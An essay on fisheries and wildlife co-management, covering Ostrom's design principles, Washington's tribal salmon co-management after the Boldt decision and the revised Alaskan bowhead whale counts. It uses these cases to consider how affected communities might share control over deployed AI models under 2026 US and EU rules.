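# Fisheries and wildlife co-management as a model for governing deployed AI

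## Co-management and the control of deployed AI models

In co-management, a government and the people who use a resource, usually a fishery, a herd or a forest, share authority and responsibility for managing it. They can share the work of writing the rules, carrying them out and punishing those who break them. Fisheries agencies turned to co-management largely because central management kept failing. As stocks fell, officials ordered smaller catches but failed to explain why, and crews who saw no point in a rule went on fishing as before. Agencies hoped that fishers who had helped write a rule would follow it, and might even help enforce it.

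An AI model in public use raises a comparable problem of authority. The company that trained it decides how it behaves, a second organisation often adds its own instructions, and the tenants, patients or translators it affects may find out only afterwards. Fisheries and wildlife agencies have about fifty years of experience, including many failures, in sharing decisions with the people they affect. Learning from that experience requires a strict definition of "co-management", because the term can also be a euphemism for arrangements in which officials decide everything.

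In consultation, the agency keeps the power to decide. It holds hearings or appoints a board of fishers, but it is free to ignore everything it hears. At the other extreme, a community may manage a resource without government involvement. *The Benefits of the Commons* (Berkes, Feeny, McCay and colleagues, 1989) described trawler crews in the New York Bight who set catch quotas among themselves, based on estimates of what the regional market would buy, and who kept others out by closing their membership and controlling the docks.

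Self-management of this kind works as long as the community can keep outsiders away. The Cree hunters of James Bay, in Quebec, had customary laws for hunting beaver, but in the 1920s the railways brought in many outside trappers, and together the two groups depleted the beaver. After 1930 the government barred outsiders from trapping there. It later legally recognized community and family territories, which made the customary laws enforceable, and the beaver recovered. Berkes and colleagues attribute the recovery to the return of local control, but the ban on outsiders, which only a state could impose, may have mattered as much.

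### The scale of co-management

Many arrangements fall between pure government control and pure self-management. Sen and Nielsen (1996), in *Fisheries Co-management*, sorted fisheries arrangements into five types by how much control the government gives up.

| Step | How a decision comes about | What the government keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Officials decide, and tell fishers towards the end of planning | The whole decision |
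| Consultative | Officials hear fishers through hearings or boards, then decide | The whole decision, including the freedom to ignore what fishers said |
| Cooperative | Officials and fishers decide together; fishers may run some matters, such as access rules, themselves | Its share of the joint decision |
| Advisory | Fishers work out the decision and the government endorses it | The endorsement |
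| Informative | Fishers decide, then tell the government | The right to hear about it, and the law that lets fishers decide |

On a strict definition, the instructive and consultative steps are not co-management, since fishers hold no authority on either. The word "advisory" is also misleading. In ordinary English, an advisory body makes recommendations that the decision-maker may reject, which on this scale is only a consultative arrangement. Sen and Nielsen's advisory step is much closer to the top of the scale, because fishers make the decision and the government approves it.

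How much that signature matters depends on whether the government may withhold it. A minister has a veto only if he or she may refuse to sign, but arrangements with and without a veto can look identical on paper for years until a hard case arrives. Decisions within the same fishery can also fall at different points on the scale. For example, the government may set the total catch alone while fishers decide who gets which stretch of water. It therefore makes more sense to place individual decisions on the scale than whole institutions.

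The scale also leaves out disagreement. Two parties who decide "together" need a deadlock rule, a procedure for when they cannot agree. Without one, whoever held the power before the partnership usually decides.

### Common-pool resources and local knowledge

Economists call fish stocks common-pool resources because it is hard to keep people out and what one person takes nobody else can have. A stock produces a surplus each year. Fishers can take that surplus indefinitely, but if they take more, the stock shrinks and so does next year's surplus. When nobody controls entry, each fisher has a reason to fish harder, because fish left in the water will probably go to someone else. As fish become scarce, the price rises, which draws in more boats.

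For a long time the standard remedies were private ownership or control by the state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), studied irrigation systems, pastures, forests and fishing grounds whose users had managed them jointly for a long time without either. She found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

- clear boundaries around the resource and the group that may use it;
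- rules that fit local conditions;
- a say for most users in changing the rules;
- monitors who are users or answer to them;
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences;
- cheap, quick ways to settle disputes;
- a government that respects the users' right to organise;
- for large resources, small local bodies nested inside larger ones.

These "design principles" describe what the surviving institutions had in common, and Ostrom stopped short of calling them necessary conditions. Some also have harmful effects in practice. Maine lobster fishers with exclusive territories caught more and larger lobsters, with less effort, than fishers whose territories overlapped, which supports the principle about boundaries. But Berkes and colleagues reported that the fishers defended their exclusive territories with surreptitious violence against intruders, which is one argument for including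 a government in the arrangement.

Whether any of this applies to software is a separate and harder question, because one person can use software without leaving less for the next. The need for local knowledge may carry over more easily.

Traditional ecological knowledge is knowledge, practice and belief about a local environment, built up and handed down by people who live from it. It includes observations that a biologist can enter in a spreadsheet, such as a fisher's remark that the herring now spawn a week earlier. It also includes rules that do not fit in a spreadsheet, such as which animals to leave alone or who may speak for a river, and the people who hold the knowledge may see no line between the two. Scientific surveys, by contrast, can cover a large area by a uniform method, but often for only a few weeks in a few years. Either source can be wrong, and much of the promise of co-management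 lies in checking each against the other. This checking is also a large part of what makes co-management difficult, because it takes time, translation, and trust between people who may have little reason to trust each other.

### How a deployed model gets its behaviour

A deployed model is one that the public or an organisation is using, rather than one still in development. Its behaviour is what it says and does, what it refuses to do, and how it treats different users. Several layers together determine this behaviour, and different people control them.

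Suppose a housing agency uses a model to answer tenants' questions about eviction notices. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. The developer is the company that trained the model and can change it. The tenants are an affected community, an identifiable group whose lives or work the model changes, even if only the agency's staff type questions into it.

The developer first trains the model to predict a very large body of text, then trains it further on example answers, ratings of its own answers by people or other models, and tasks whose results can be checked. This later training strongly affects whether the model will tell a tenant that a notice looks unlawful or will only suggest seeing a lawyer. The developer picks the data, writes the instructions for the raters and decides what to reward, and tenants have no part in these decisions.

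Many developers also write a model specification, which some call a constitution, describing how the model should behave. It might cover how frank the model should be about legal risk, or whose wishes prevail when the deployer and the user want different things. Developers use it to produce training examples and to grade answers. The trained model sometimes departs from the specification, which does not bind it as program code would. The developer writes and amends the text, though a few companies have sought the public's views.

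The deployer then adds its own instructions, usually as text the model receives before each conversation. The housing agency might tell the model to discuss only the agency's procedures, to answer in Spanish as well as English, or never to comment on whether a notice is valid. This last instruction could matter more to a tenant than anything in the specification, and the agency can write it in an afternoon without telling anyone. The developer limits what deployers can tell the model to do, so the agency probably could not get it to threaten people.

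Usage rules are contractual terms that list what deployers and users may not do with the model. The developer enforces them with automatic filters and account suspensions. A filter can block an answer that the model itself would have given, so users find it hard to tell the effects of the rules from the model's own behaviour.

The last stage is monitoring and the updates that follow from it. The developer watches for misuse and errors, and the agency, as deployer, may also review conversations. If either sees a problem, the agency can rewrite its instructions, or the developer can retrain, replace or withdraw the model. An update made for a different reason can also change the answers tenants get. Whoever decides what counts as an error has a good deal of power at this stage, as do the people who count the fish in a fishery.

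Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. A deployer with enough skill and hardware can retrain the model, remove the developer's filters and keep running a version the developer has abandoned. Whoever holds a copy controls everything after the original training, so an agreement with the developer alone would leave out most of the people in control.

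### What governments can require in December 2026

The United States has no general federal licensing law for AI models, but the federal government has shown that it can stop access to one. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, says developers may choose whether to submit a model before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department with a budget of $15 million. It also reports that on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton is arguing for mandatory vetting and so has reason to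 stress how arbitrary this was. Even so, the episode shows the government using a blunt form of control that reached every user of a deployed model at once.

The White House has since preferred to seek agreement with AI companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord behind these deadlines is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies choose the auditors, so the arrangement differs from Ostrom's, in which monitors answer to the users.

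Two states have enacted binding duties for AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework (their own account of how they assess and limit severe risks) and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under its main terms, as summarized in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Most regulation of the largest models now seems to be moving toward published frameworks, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around them. These frameworks address catastrophic risks, so a model that gives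 tenants bad advice would normally fall well below the reporting threshold.

The European Union's AI Act covers more of ordinary life. It bans some uses outright, imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. The stand-alone systems on its high-risk list include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Affected communities are easiest to identify in these uses. An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for them to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The same amendment banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, with effect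 from 2 December 2026. It also gave the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Congress has stronger measures in front of it, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

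- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as writing into law what the administration already does in practice.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations, private auditors under government licence. In the July version, summarised in Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk had 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order. Developers would pay the auditors who examine them, and Sexton warns that badly designed auditors could become rubber stamps.
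- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government standards. CAISI could also make companies keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to use it (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

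The federal proposals also differ on how much they leave to the states. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three main bills now under consideration would override stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The difference matters to anyone hoping to try co-management in one state or city first.

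These laws mostly give affected people information and a way to complain. Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a deployer relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that seriously affects them. Once the postponed rules apply, employers will also have to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. In California, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

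The SAFE AI Act might be stronger, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Depending on the final wording, an injured person could then claim damages after the harm, and fear of such claims might change how developers train their models. But the right to claim damages would not give people a vote beforehand. Under all these laws and proposals, decisions about a model's behaviour rest with the developer, the deployer, a regulator or a court, and affected communities have no share in them.

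Somewhat oddly, developers fill both roles on the fisheries scale. Their arrangement with the American states looks most like the informative step, with developers in the fishers' place, since a developer writes its own safety framework, follows it and tells the government. With affected communities, developers take the government's place, and the arrangement looks like the instructive step. A developer may publish its specification and even ask for comments, which would move the arrangement up to consultative, but it can stop doing both the next year.

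To get any higher, the tenants in the example would need a binding right to make or block a decision, meaning one that a court or an arbitrator will enforce. It is not obvious which decisions that right should cover. The tenants could hardly share in deciding how a company trains a model that serves hundreds of millions of people, but they might reasonably share in deciding what the housing agency tells that model about eviction notices, what counts as a wrong answer, and who counts the wrong answers. It is also unclear who would speak for them and whether they could afford their own expert. Native fishers and hunters have faced versions of all these difficulties, sometimes with a treaty and sometimes with only a seat on a board. The practical question in their cases is which decisions an authority can share, with whom, and what makes the sharing effective when the two sides disagree.

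## Washington State salmon: tribes with a legal right to half the catch

In western Washington, 20 Native American tribes and the state government jointly decide each year who may catch salmon, where and when. The tribes take part as governments with a right to half the catch, and a federal court can enforce that right. The arrangement has divided the catch reasonably well, but salmon populations have kept declining.

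### The treaties and the Boldt decision

Between 1854 and 1856, tribes around Puget Sound and on the coast signed five treaties that gave most of their land to the United States. The tribes kept the right to fish at their "usual and accustomed grounds", on and off the reservations, "in common with all citizens of the Territory". Few settlers cared about salmon at the time, but canneries soon made it valuable. Puget Sound had three canneries in 1894 and 24 by 1905. Commercial crews caught much of the salmon before it reached the tribes' fishing places, and the state banned weirs, the fences that tribal fishers built across rivers to trap fish.

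The state defended its bans as conservation. One banned nets for steelhead, a sea-going trout, but allowed hook and line. Only tribal members fished with nets, so the rule in effect gave the entire catch to anglers. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1973.

For decades, state and local officers arrested tribal members who fished off their reservations, and beat some of them. In the 1960s, tribal members and their supporters protested by fishing openly, and police arrested the actor Marlon Brando at one protest. Scott Schuyler, an Upper Skagit elder, told Cascadia Daily News that his first memory of eating salmon is from 1974, when he was ten.

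In 1970 the federal government sued Washington on behalf of the tribes. Judge George Boldt heard roughly 50 witnesses, including tribal members who gave oral history about the treaties and fishing. Boldt could have excluded the oral history as hearsay, but he accepted it, along with research by the anthropologist Barbara Lane. The state produced no evidence that tribal fishing had harmed the runs.

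Boldt's ruling of February 1974, usually called the Boldt decision, depended on how he read the words "in common with". He took them to mean that each side could catch up to half of the harvestable fish in runs that passed the tribes' traditional fishing grounds. Harvestable fish were those left over once enough had escaped to spawn. The state could restrict tribal fishing only to preserve a run, and only if restricting everyone else would not be enough. Before the ruling, the tribes had taken less than 5 percent of the harvest.

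Washington resisted for years. Fishing associations sued in state court to block the new rules, the state's attorney general took their side, and they won in the Washington Supreme Court. When the state would not enforce the division, Boldt took over the fishery and sent the Coast Guard and the federal fisheries service to police it. One of the appeals judges who upheld the ruling complained that the state had forced Boldt to become a "perpetual fishmaster". Some protesters rammed Coast Guard boats. Ed Johnstone, a Quinault fisherman who later chaired the tribes' joint fisheries commission, told Cascadia Daily News that people shot at tribal crews and tore up their nets.

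In July 1979 the US Supreme Court upheld most of Boldt's ruling and confirmed that a federal court could take over enforcement if the state refused. The justices treated half as a maximum, which a court could lower if a tribe needed less to make a moderate living. By 1984, ten years after winning their case, the tribes were taking 49 percent of the harvest. For much of that decade, their right had depended on a judge who was willing to send boats to enforce it.

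The right also caused disputes between tribes. Each tribe may fish only where its ancestors fished in about 1855, and little evidence survives of where they fished. The original case has led to more than 80 further proceedings, many of them between tribes, and some were still under way in 2026.

### How the two governments set a season

A right to half the salmon run means little until both sides agree on the size of the run. After the ruling, the tribes founded the Northwest Indian Fisheries Commission, which gave them technical help while they built up their own fisheries departments, according to a case study from Evergreen State College. The tribes now employ their own biologists and hydrologists, who can check the state's figures. Having these experts may have mattered nearly as much as the right itself, because a tribe without biologists would have had to calculate its share from whatever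 figure the state chose.

For Puget Sound, the basic rules are in the *Puget Sound Salmon Management Plan* (1985), which the state's fisheries department and 17 tribes wrote together. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *United States v. Washington* (1985), adopted the plan as a court order, so a party that breaks it is disobeying a judge. Under the plan, the two sides work out the catch in four steps:

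1. State and tribal biologists forecast how many salmon of each stock will return. They exchange their forecasts, with a measure of how uncertain each one is, and must settle any differences by a fixed date.
2. They agree on how many fish must escape the nets to spawn. For most wild stocks, this is the number that would allow the largest catch year after year. For hatchery fish, it is the number the hatchery needs for breeding.
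3. They subtract the spawners from the forecast, which leaves the harvestable surplus.
4. They divide the surplus in half, separately for each species and each region of origin. A tribe whose own river has a bad year therefore does not have to accept fish from somewhere else as its share.

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that the biologists forecast 100,000 coho salmon for one region and agree that 40,000 must spawn. The surplus is 60,000 fish, and each side may catch 30,000. The plan also states the limit as a maximum harvest rate:

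maximum harvest rate = (run size − spawning goal) ÷ run size = (100,000 − 40,000) ÷ 100,000 = 60 percent

Now suppose a weaker stock from another region swims through the same water. It has 20,000 fish, of which 14,000 must spawn, so its maximum catch rate is 30 percent. Nets cannot separate the two stocks, so the plan applies the lower rate to both. Crews there can take only 30,000 of the stronger stock. To catch the other 30,000, they have to fish closer to its home river, after the two stocks have separated.

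The plan also creates a debt when one side exceeds its share by more than 5 percent of the combined shares. Each year the side in debt gives up 15 percent of its share or a quarter of the debt, whichever is larger, unless the parties agree otherwise. For example, if non-tribal crews finished the season with 36,000 fish and the tribes with 24,000, the state's side would be 6,000 fish over its share of 30,000, an excess of 10 percent of the combined shares. If its share was again 30,000 the following year, it would give up 4,500 fish that year and the last 1,500 the year after.

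State and tribal officials negotiate which crews fish where, and in which weeks, at a yearly series of meetings called North of Falcon, named after Cape Falcon in Oregon, the southern edge of the area they cover. The state and the tribes meet as governments, together with federal fisheries officials. Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *WSR 26-13-053* (2026) describes separate public meetings where anglers and commercial crews can comment on the forecasts and the proposed seasons. In 2026 these meetings began with the forecasts on 27 February, according to The Daily World.

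Over the same weeks, the Pacific Fishery Management Council, a federal body where the state and the tribes both have seats, sets the seasons for waters between 3 and 200 miles offshore. The state and the tribes tentatively agreed on the 2026–27 seasons on 12 April, during the Council's meeting in Portland, according to the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Washington recreational salmon fishing seasons tentatively set for 2026-2027* (2026).

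The outcome for Puget Sound is a List of Agreed Fisheries. The list is an agreement between governments, not a set of regulations, so each government then makes rules for its own fishers. The state adopted its commercial rules on 11 June 2026, two days after a public hearing. On Sen and Nielsen's scale, the tribes are at the cooperative step because neither government can overrule the other. In northern Canada's polar bear arrangements, by contrast, a minister can change a board's decision. Anglers are only at the consultative step, and they rely on the state to argue for them.

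Federal law also limits the catch. Puget Sound Chinook salmon have been listed as threatened since 1999, and the state and tribes must keep the catch of each Chinook stock below a federally approved ceiling. The Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife (2016) explained to its commission that the approved plan did not divide the catch under that ceiling. The state and tribes had to negotiate fisheries that would fit under it. Crews fishing for other species also catch some Chinook, so a weak Chinook stock can shut down fishing for a plentiful species.

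All this planning rests on forecasts, which were often unreliable by the 1985 plan's own account. Managers therefore re-estimate the run during the season as the fish arrive. Fish buyers report their purchases daily, and either government can open or close fishing at short notice. After the season, the two sides write a joint report and must record in it any data they still disagree about.

### Disputes over numbers, and the breakdown of 2016

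The 1985 plan separates technical disputes from disputes over policy or law. In both cases the parties first try to settle the matter themselves, and either side can then insist on a mediator from a panel that both have approved. If mediation of a technical dispute fails, the matter goes to a Fisheries Advisory Board, chaired by a technical expert from a group the parties chose in advance. Despite its name, the board makes decisions that bind both sides unless a court rules otherwise or they negotiate a different settlement. Neither side may take a technical dispute to court until the board has heard it.

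Fish keep moving while a hearing is arranged, so during the season a potential chair must be available at 24 hours' notice or less. Decisions made during the season apply only to that season and set no precedent. This probably makes losing easier, since a tribe can accept an unwelcome estimate in August without having to accept its method the next year.

The plan also requires all parties to have equal access to the data, at similar cost and at the same time. Without this, the board would mostly be choosing between the state's analysis and a tribe's guess. The parties set the procedure to expire at the end of 1986 unless they asked the court to extend it. If it expired, the earlier court orders that set up the Fisheries Advisory Board would take effect again.

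The plan, however, does not guarantee that a dispute over policy will be resolved. If mediation fails, either side can go to court, or both can agree to arbitration. The state and the tribes had such a dispute in 2016, when coho forecasts were extremely low. Both sides accepted that they had to cut fishing, but according to the Associated Press's *State, tribes pursue separate plans for Puget Sound salmon* (2016), they disagreed about which cuts to make and who should bear them.

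The tribes planned to close all fishing aimed at coho except in a few places with surplus hatchery fish, as set out in Northwest Treaty Tribes' *Salmon Co-Managers Will Seek Separate Federal Fisheries Permits for Fisheries*. Jim Unsworth, director of the state's wildlife department, walked out of the talks in April. He said the tribes wanted anglers to give up essentially all coho fishing in Puget Sound, according to MyNorthwest's *Relations between Washington tribes, state and fishermen reach historic low point* (2016). Extended talks also failed, although the Puyallup Tribe offered a proposal that it said would meet the federal targets for several Chinook populations.

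For 30 years the state and the tribes had sent the federal government a joint plan and received a joint permit to fish in waters with threatened species. Without an agreement they had no permit, and salmon fishing in Puget Sound had to stop on 1 May, the first day of the new season. Each side prepared its own application. Federal officials would have made the final decision on both, and nobody knew whether the state would get an answer in time for its anglers.

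After several more weeks of negotiation, the two sides reached a deal that was expected to save the summer season, according to Peninsula Daily News' *State, tribal co-managers reach deal on Strait of Juan de Fuca*. The deadlock rule that mattered in 2016, that nobody could fish unless the two sides agreed, was therefore outside the plan. Such a rule pushes both sides to settle, but it puts more pressure on the side with more to lose from a closure. In 2016 that may well have been the state, since the tribes had already decided to give up most of their coho fishing.

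A similar rule for a deployed model would require switching it off until the parties agreed. Switching off the housing agency's eviction service might hurt the tenants more than the agency.

### Habitat and the culvert case

The Boldt decision gave the tribes half of the harvestable fish, but when a run fails there may be nothing to harvest. Schuyler's tribe last fished for wild spring Chinook on the Skagit River in 1988 and for chum in 2007. Non-tribal commercial fishing has almost disappeared from Washington's inland waters. In its 2024 salmon report, the state listed 14 kinds of salmon and steelhead as at risk under federal law. Six were improving and eight were struggling or in crisis, according to the Washington Recreation and Conservation Office.

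Other runs are still large. The Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife (2025) forecast about 1.36 million fall chum for Puget Sound in 2025, about 577,000 of them from hatcheries. By contrast, the 2026 Chinook negotiations were over very small numbers of fish. At Sekiu, on the Strait of Juan de Fuca, the anglers' summer quota of hatchery Chinook fell from 3,506 to 2,506 in exchange for the return of an April fishery, Peninsula Daily News reported.

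State biologists blame the decline of Puget Sound Chinook partly on past heavy fishing and partly on damage to the rivers. The state and the tribes can agree each spring to restrict fishing. But farms, cities, dams and roads also affect how many young salmon survive, and decisions about them are mostly made outside those talks. Lisa Wilson, vice chair of the tribes' fisheries commission, told Cascadia Daily News that without the Boldt decision the salmon would already be gone. She may be right, but there is no way to test the claim.

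The tribes tried in court to extend their treaty right to cover salmon habitat. In a later phase of the same case, a judge ruled that the treaties barred the state from damaging that habitat, but an appeals court left the question open. In 2001, twenty-one tribes, joined by the federal government, returned with a narrower claim about culverts, the pipes that carry streams under roads. A culvert that is too steep or ends high above the stream stops salmon from reaching their spawning grounds.

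A federal court ruled in 2007 that the state had broken the treaties by building and keeping culverts that shrank the salmon runs. In 2013 it ordered Washington to replace the most harmful ones under state highways by 2030. The state lost its first appeal and went to the US Supreme Court, where the justices split evenly in 2018 and issued no opinion, according to Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Tie Vote In U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Lower Court Rulings*. The tie left the lower court's ruling in force but set no national precedent.

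Under the order, the state had corrected 176 culverts and improved access to 655 miles of habitat by June 2025, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Federal court injunction for fish passage*. Surveyors found salmon or steelhead spawning above more than half of the recently completed projects. But the department needs more money to open 90 percent of the potential habitat, as the court ordered. In 2024 state leaders told the tribes that the state would miss a key deadline, and in March 2025 the two sides asked the judge to send the case to mediation, as Reicher reported in the *Seattle Times*.

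The order also fits rivers poorly because it covers only the state's own culverts, while other owners' barriers can block the same stream. A *Seattle Times* investigation, available from the Pulitzer Prizes, put the cost at up to $7.8 billion and showed how the state could spend money without opening much habitat. At Sunset Creek, the state approved a new highway crossing even though a pile of boulders and two raised pipes blocked the stream a third of a mile farther up. Hundreds of barriers like these belonged to other owners.

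Similarly, tenants who shared control of the housing agency's instructions to a deployed model would still have no say over how the developer trained it, and a change in training could undo what they had agreed with the agency. Even with a treaty, the tribes needed 17 years of litigation to gain partial control over one cause of damage upstream.

### Agreements without a court-ordered share

Most tribes that manage land or water with a government have no court ruling like the Boldt decision to support them. On 1 December 2026 California announced an agreement to "co-govern and co-manage" about 375 square miles of coastal waters with the Trinidad Rancheria, the Pulikla Tribe of Yurok People and the Tolowa Dee-ni' Nation. The three tribes had declared the area an Indigenous Marine Stewardship Area in 2023, and California is the first state to recognise one formally. The partners will set shared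 conservation priorities, exchange data and speed up research led by the tribes, according to Newsroom America's *California Signs First-Ever Agreement With Tribes to Co-Manage 375 Square Miles* (2026).

The agreement does not change the legal powers of the tribes or the state agencies, and it adds no state regulations. The partners promise to inform each other's decisions, and state agencies will take part in an advisory council that the tribes have designated. On a strict definition this is closer to consultation than to co-management, though the state has joined the tribes' council instead of inviting tribal members onto its own.

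The agreement follows a 2024 state law that encourages such arrangements but does not require them. When the law passed, Fawn Murphy, chair of the Pulikla Tribe, said it would create a path to "true co-governance and co-management", according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *New California Law Means Clearer Path for Tribes to Co-Manage Lands* (2024). The 2026 agreement may be a step on that path, because shared data and tribal research could give the three tribes the kind of expertise that Washington's tribes had to build after 1974. But if the state and the tribes disagree about a fishery, each keeps the powers it had before.

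A national assessment published in November 2026 gives some idea of what tribes themselves want from such agreements. The Native American Rights Fund, a legal organisation, spent a year on it with Native Americans in Philanthropy, gathering the views of tribal leaders, practitioners and holders of cultural knowledge. Native American Rights Fund's *Tribal Cooperative Agreements* (2026) lists four conditions that tribes regard as essential:

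- respect for tribal sovereignty and treaty rights;
- real shared authority over decisions;
- long-term relationships built on trust;
- enough money, staff and technical support.

These are the judgements of people with experience of the agreements, not findings from a comparison of how fish or forests fared under different kinds of agreement. Washington's history fits most of the list, but trust came late. In 1974 the state was defying a federal court and tribal crews were being shot at. The two sides learned to work together after the ruling made it impossible for the state to manage the salmon without the tribes.

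## Alaskan bowhead whales: a disputed count settled by joint research

In June 1977 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which member governments regulate whaling, banned the hunting of bowhead whales in Alaska. Iñupiat and Yupik villages had hunted bowheads for centuries, and the IWC's rules had always exempted Indigenous hunters. But commercial fleets had heavily depleted the species in the nineteenth century, and US government biologists now estimated that fewer than 1,000 bowheads remained in the population that migrates past northern Alaska. Reports for that year listed 111 strikes, according to the North Slope Borough Department of Wildlife Management's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice*. A strike is a hit with a harpoon or an explosive charge, whether or not the crew lands the whale. If both numbers were right, crews hit more than a tenth of the population that year.

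The IWC voted 16 to 0 for the ban. *On the edges of extinction* (Åman 2024), a study of the IWC's records, found that the Commission had never heard from the villages before it voted. Whaling captains responded by forming the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission (AEWC). They had no court ruling like the Boldt decision, so a great deal depended on the whale count used to justify the ban, which they thought was far too low.

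### Whales under the ice

Each spring, bowheads swim past Barrow, now called Utqiaġvik, along leads, which are long cracks of open water in the sea ice. Biologists counted the whales from the edge of the ice. When a lead closed, the biologists assumed the migration had stopped until the lead reopened.

The whalers knew it had not. Bowheads kept travelling under the ice, breaking it with the tops of their heads to breathe, and many passed too far out for anyone on the edge to see. "There are a lot of bowheads out there that the scientists aren't counting," said Harry Brower Sr., a senior whaling captain. Brower had worked as a carpenter at the Naval Arctic Research Laboratory in Barrow and shared what he knew about arctic animals with researchers for more than thirty years, according to Project Jukebox, an oral history archive at the University of Alaska Fairbanks.

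If Brower was right, the official count was systematically too low because it missed whales that passed under closed ice or beyond the horizon.

### Estimating the whales nobody saw

Biologists can correct a count if they know what share of the animals they are missing. The simplest form of the estimate is:

estimated whales = whales counted ÷ probability of detecting a whale

In 1978 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency, measured that probability with two camps on the ice (NOAA, *A Special Report to the International Whaling Commission*, 1978). South Camp kept the main count and radioed each sighting to North Camp, 833 metres farther along the whales' route. North Camp noted any whales South Camp had missed but never radioed back, because a reply might have alerted South Camp to a whale it had not yet seen.

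By this test South Camp missed about 20.7 percent of the whales, so its probability of detecting one was 0.793. After adjusting for unwatched hours and for whales that observers might have counted twice, the biologists had a count of 1,795:

1,795 ÷ 0.793 ≈ 2,264 whales

The true share of missed whales could have been anywhere from 12 to 30 percent, and the population range was 1,783 to 2,865.

Whalers supplied some of the data. In late April the ice partly closed in front of South Camp, but the water stayed open farther south, where whaling crews counted 344 whales in about 67 hours. Their watches made up 6 percent of the season's observation time but accounted for nearly a fifth of the whales in the biologists' first index.

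But the two camps could only measure how many whales observers missed within sight of the ice edge. To test the claim about whales farther out, researchers needed hydrophones, which are underwater microphones. NOAA tried one in 1978 and recorded 13.5 hours of tape, most of it with bowhead calls. From about 1984, census teams used several at once. A call reaches each hydrophone at a slightly different moment, and researchers can work out the whale's position from the differences. According to the North Slope Borough Department of Wildlife Management's *Acoustic Data Collection During the Ice-Based Census*, the share of calls from more than 4 kilometres offshore then gives a correction for the whales that were too far away for observers to see.

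Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers count 3,000 whales. A second team finds that they detect 80 percent of the whales that pass within view, and the hydrophones place 60 percent of all calls within view. The estimate is then:

3,000 ÷ (0.8 × 0.6) = 6,250 whales

Without hydrophones, the biologists would have made only the first correction, which gives 3,750 whales (3,000 ÷ 0.8). The second correction assumes that whales far from the ice edge call about as often as those near it.

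The clearest evidence for Brower's claim came in the spring of 1985. Observers near Point Barrow saw 117 bowheads over four days of heavy ice. George, Clark and colleagues used both calls and sightings to estimate that 665 had passed, so the observers had seen fewer than one in five. Hydrophones also tracked whales under the ice as far as 20 kilometres from its edge. The IWC agreed to corrections for closed leads and for whales beyond viewing distance, which roughly doubled the population estimates.

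### From 2,264 whales to about 17,000

| Season | Method | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, as first reported | Observers on the ice | 2,264 | 1,783–2,865 |
| 2001 | Observers on the ice | 10,470 | 8,100–13,500 |
| 2011 | Observers, hydrophones and aircraft | 16,892 | 15,704–18,928 |
| 2019 | Observers on the ice, no hydrophones | 12,505 | 7,994–19,560 |
| 2019 | Aircraft | 17,175 | – |

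This rise came partly from better counting and partly from population growth. The population grew by about 3.7 percent a year from 1978 to 2011, according to the North Slope Borough Department of Wildlife Management's *Ice-Based Census*. At that rate, 2,264 whales would have become only about 7,500 over those 33 years. Biologists later recalculated the 1978 estimate with the newer corrections and got about 4,800. The same growth from 4,800 gives nearly 16,000 whales, close to the 2011 estimate.

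The revision also means that crews in the 1977 hunt had hit a little over 2 percent of the population, rather than more than 10 percent.

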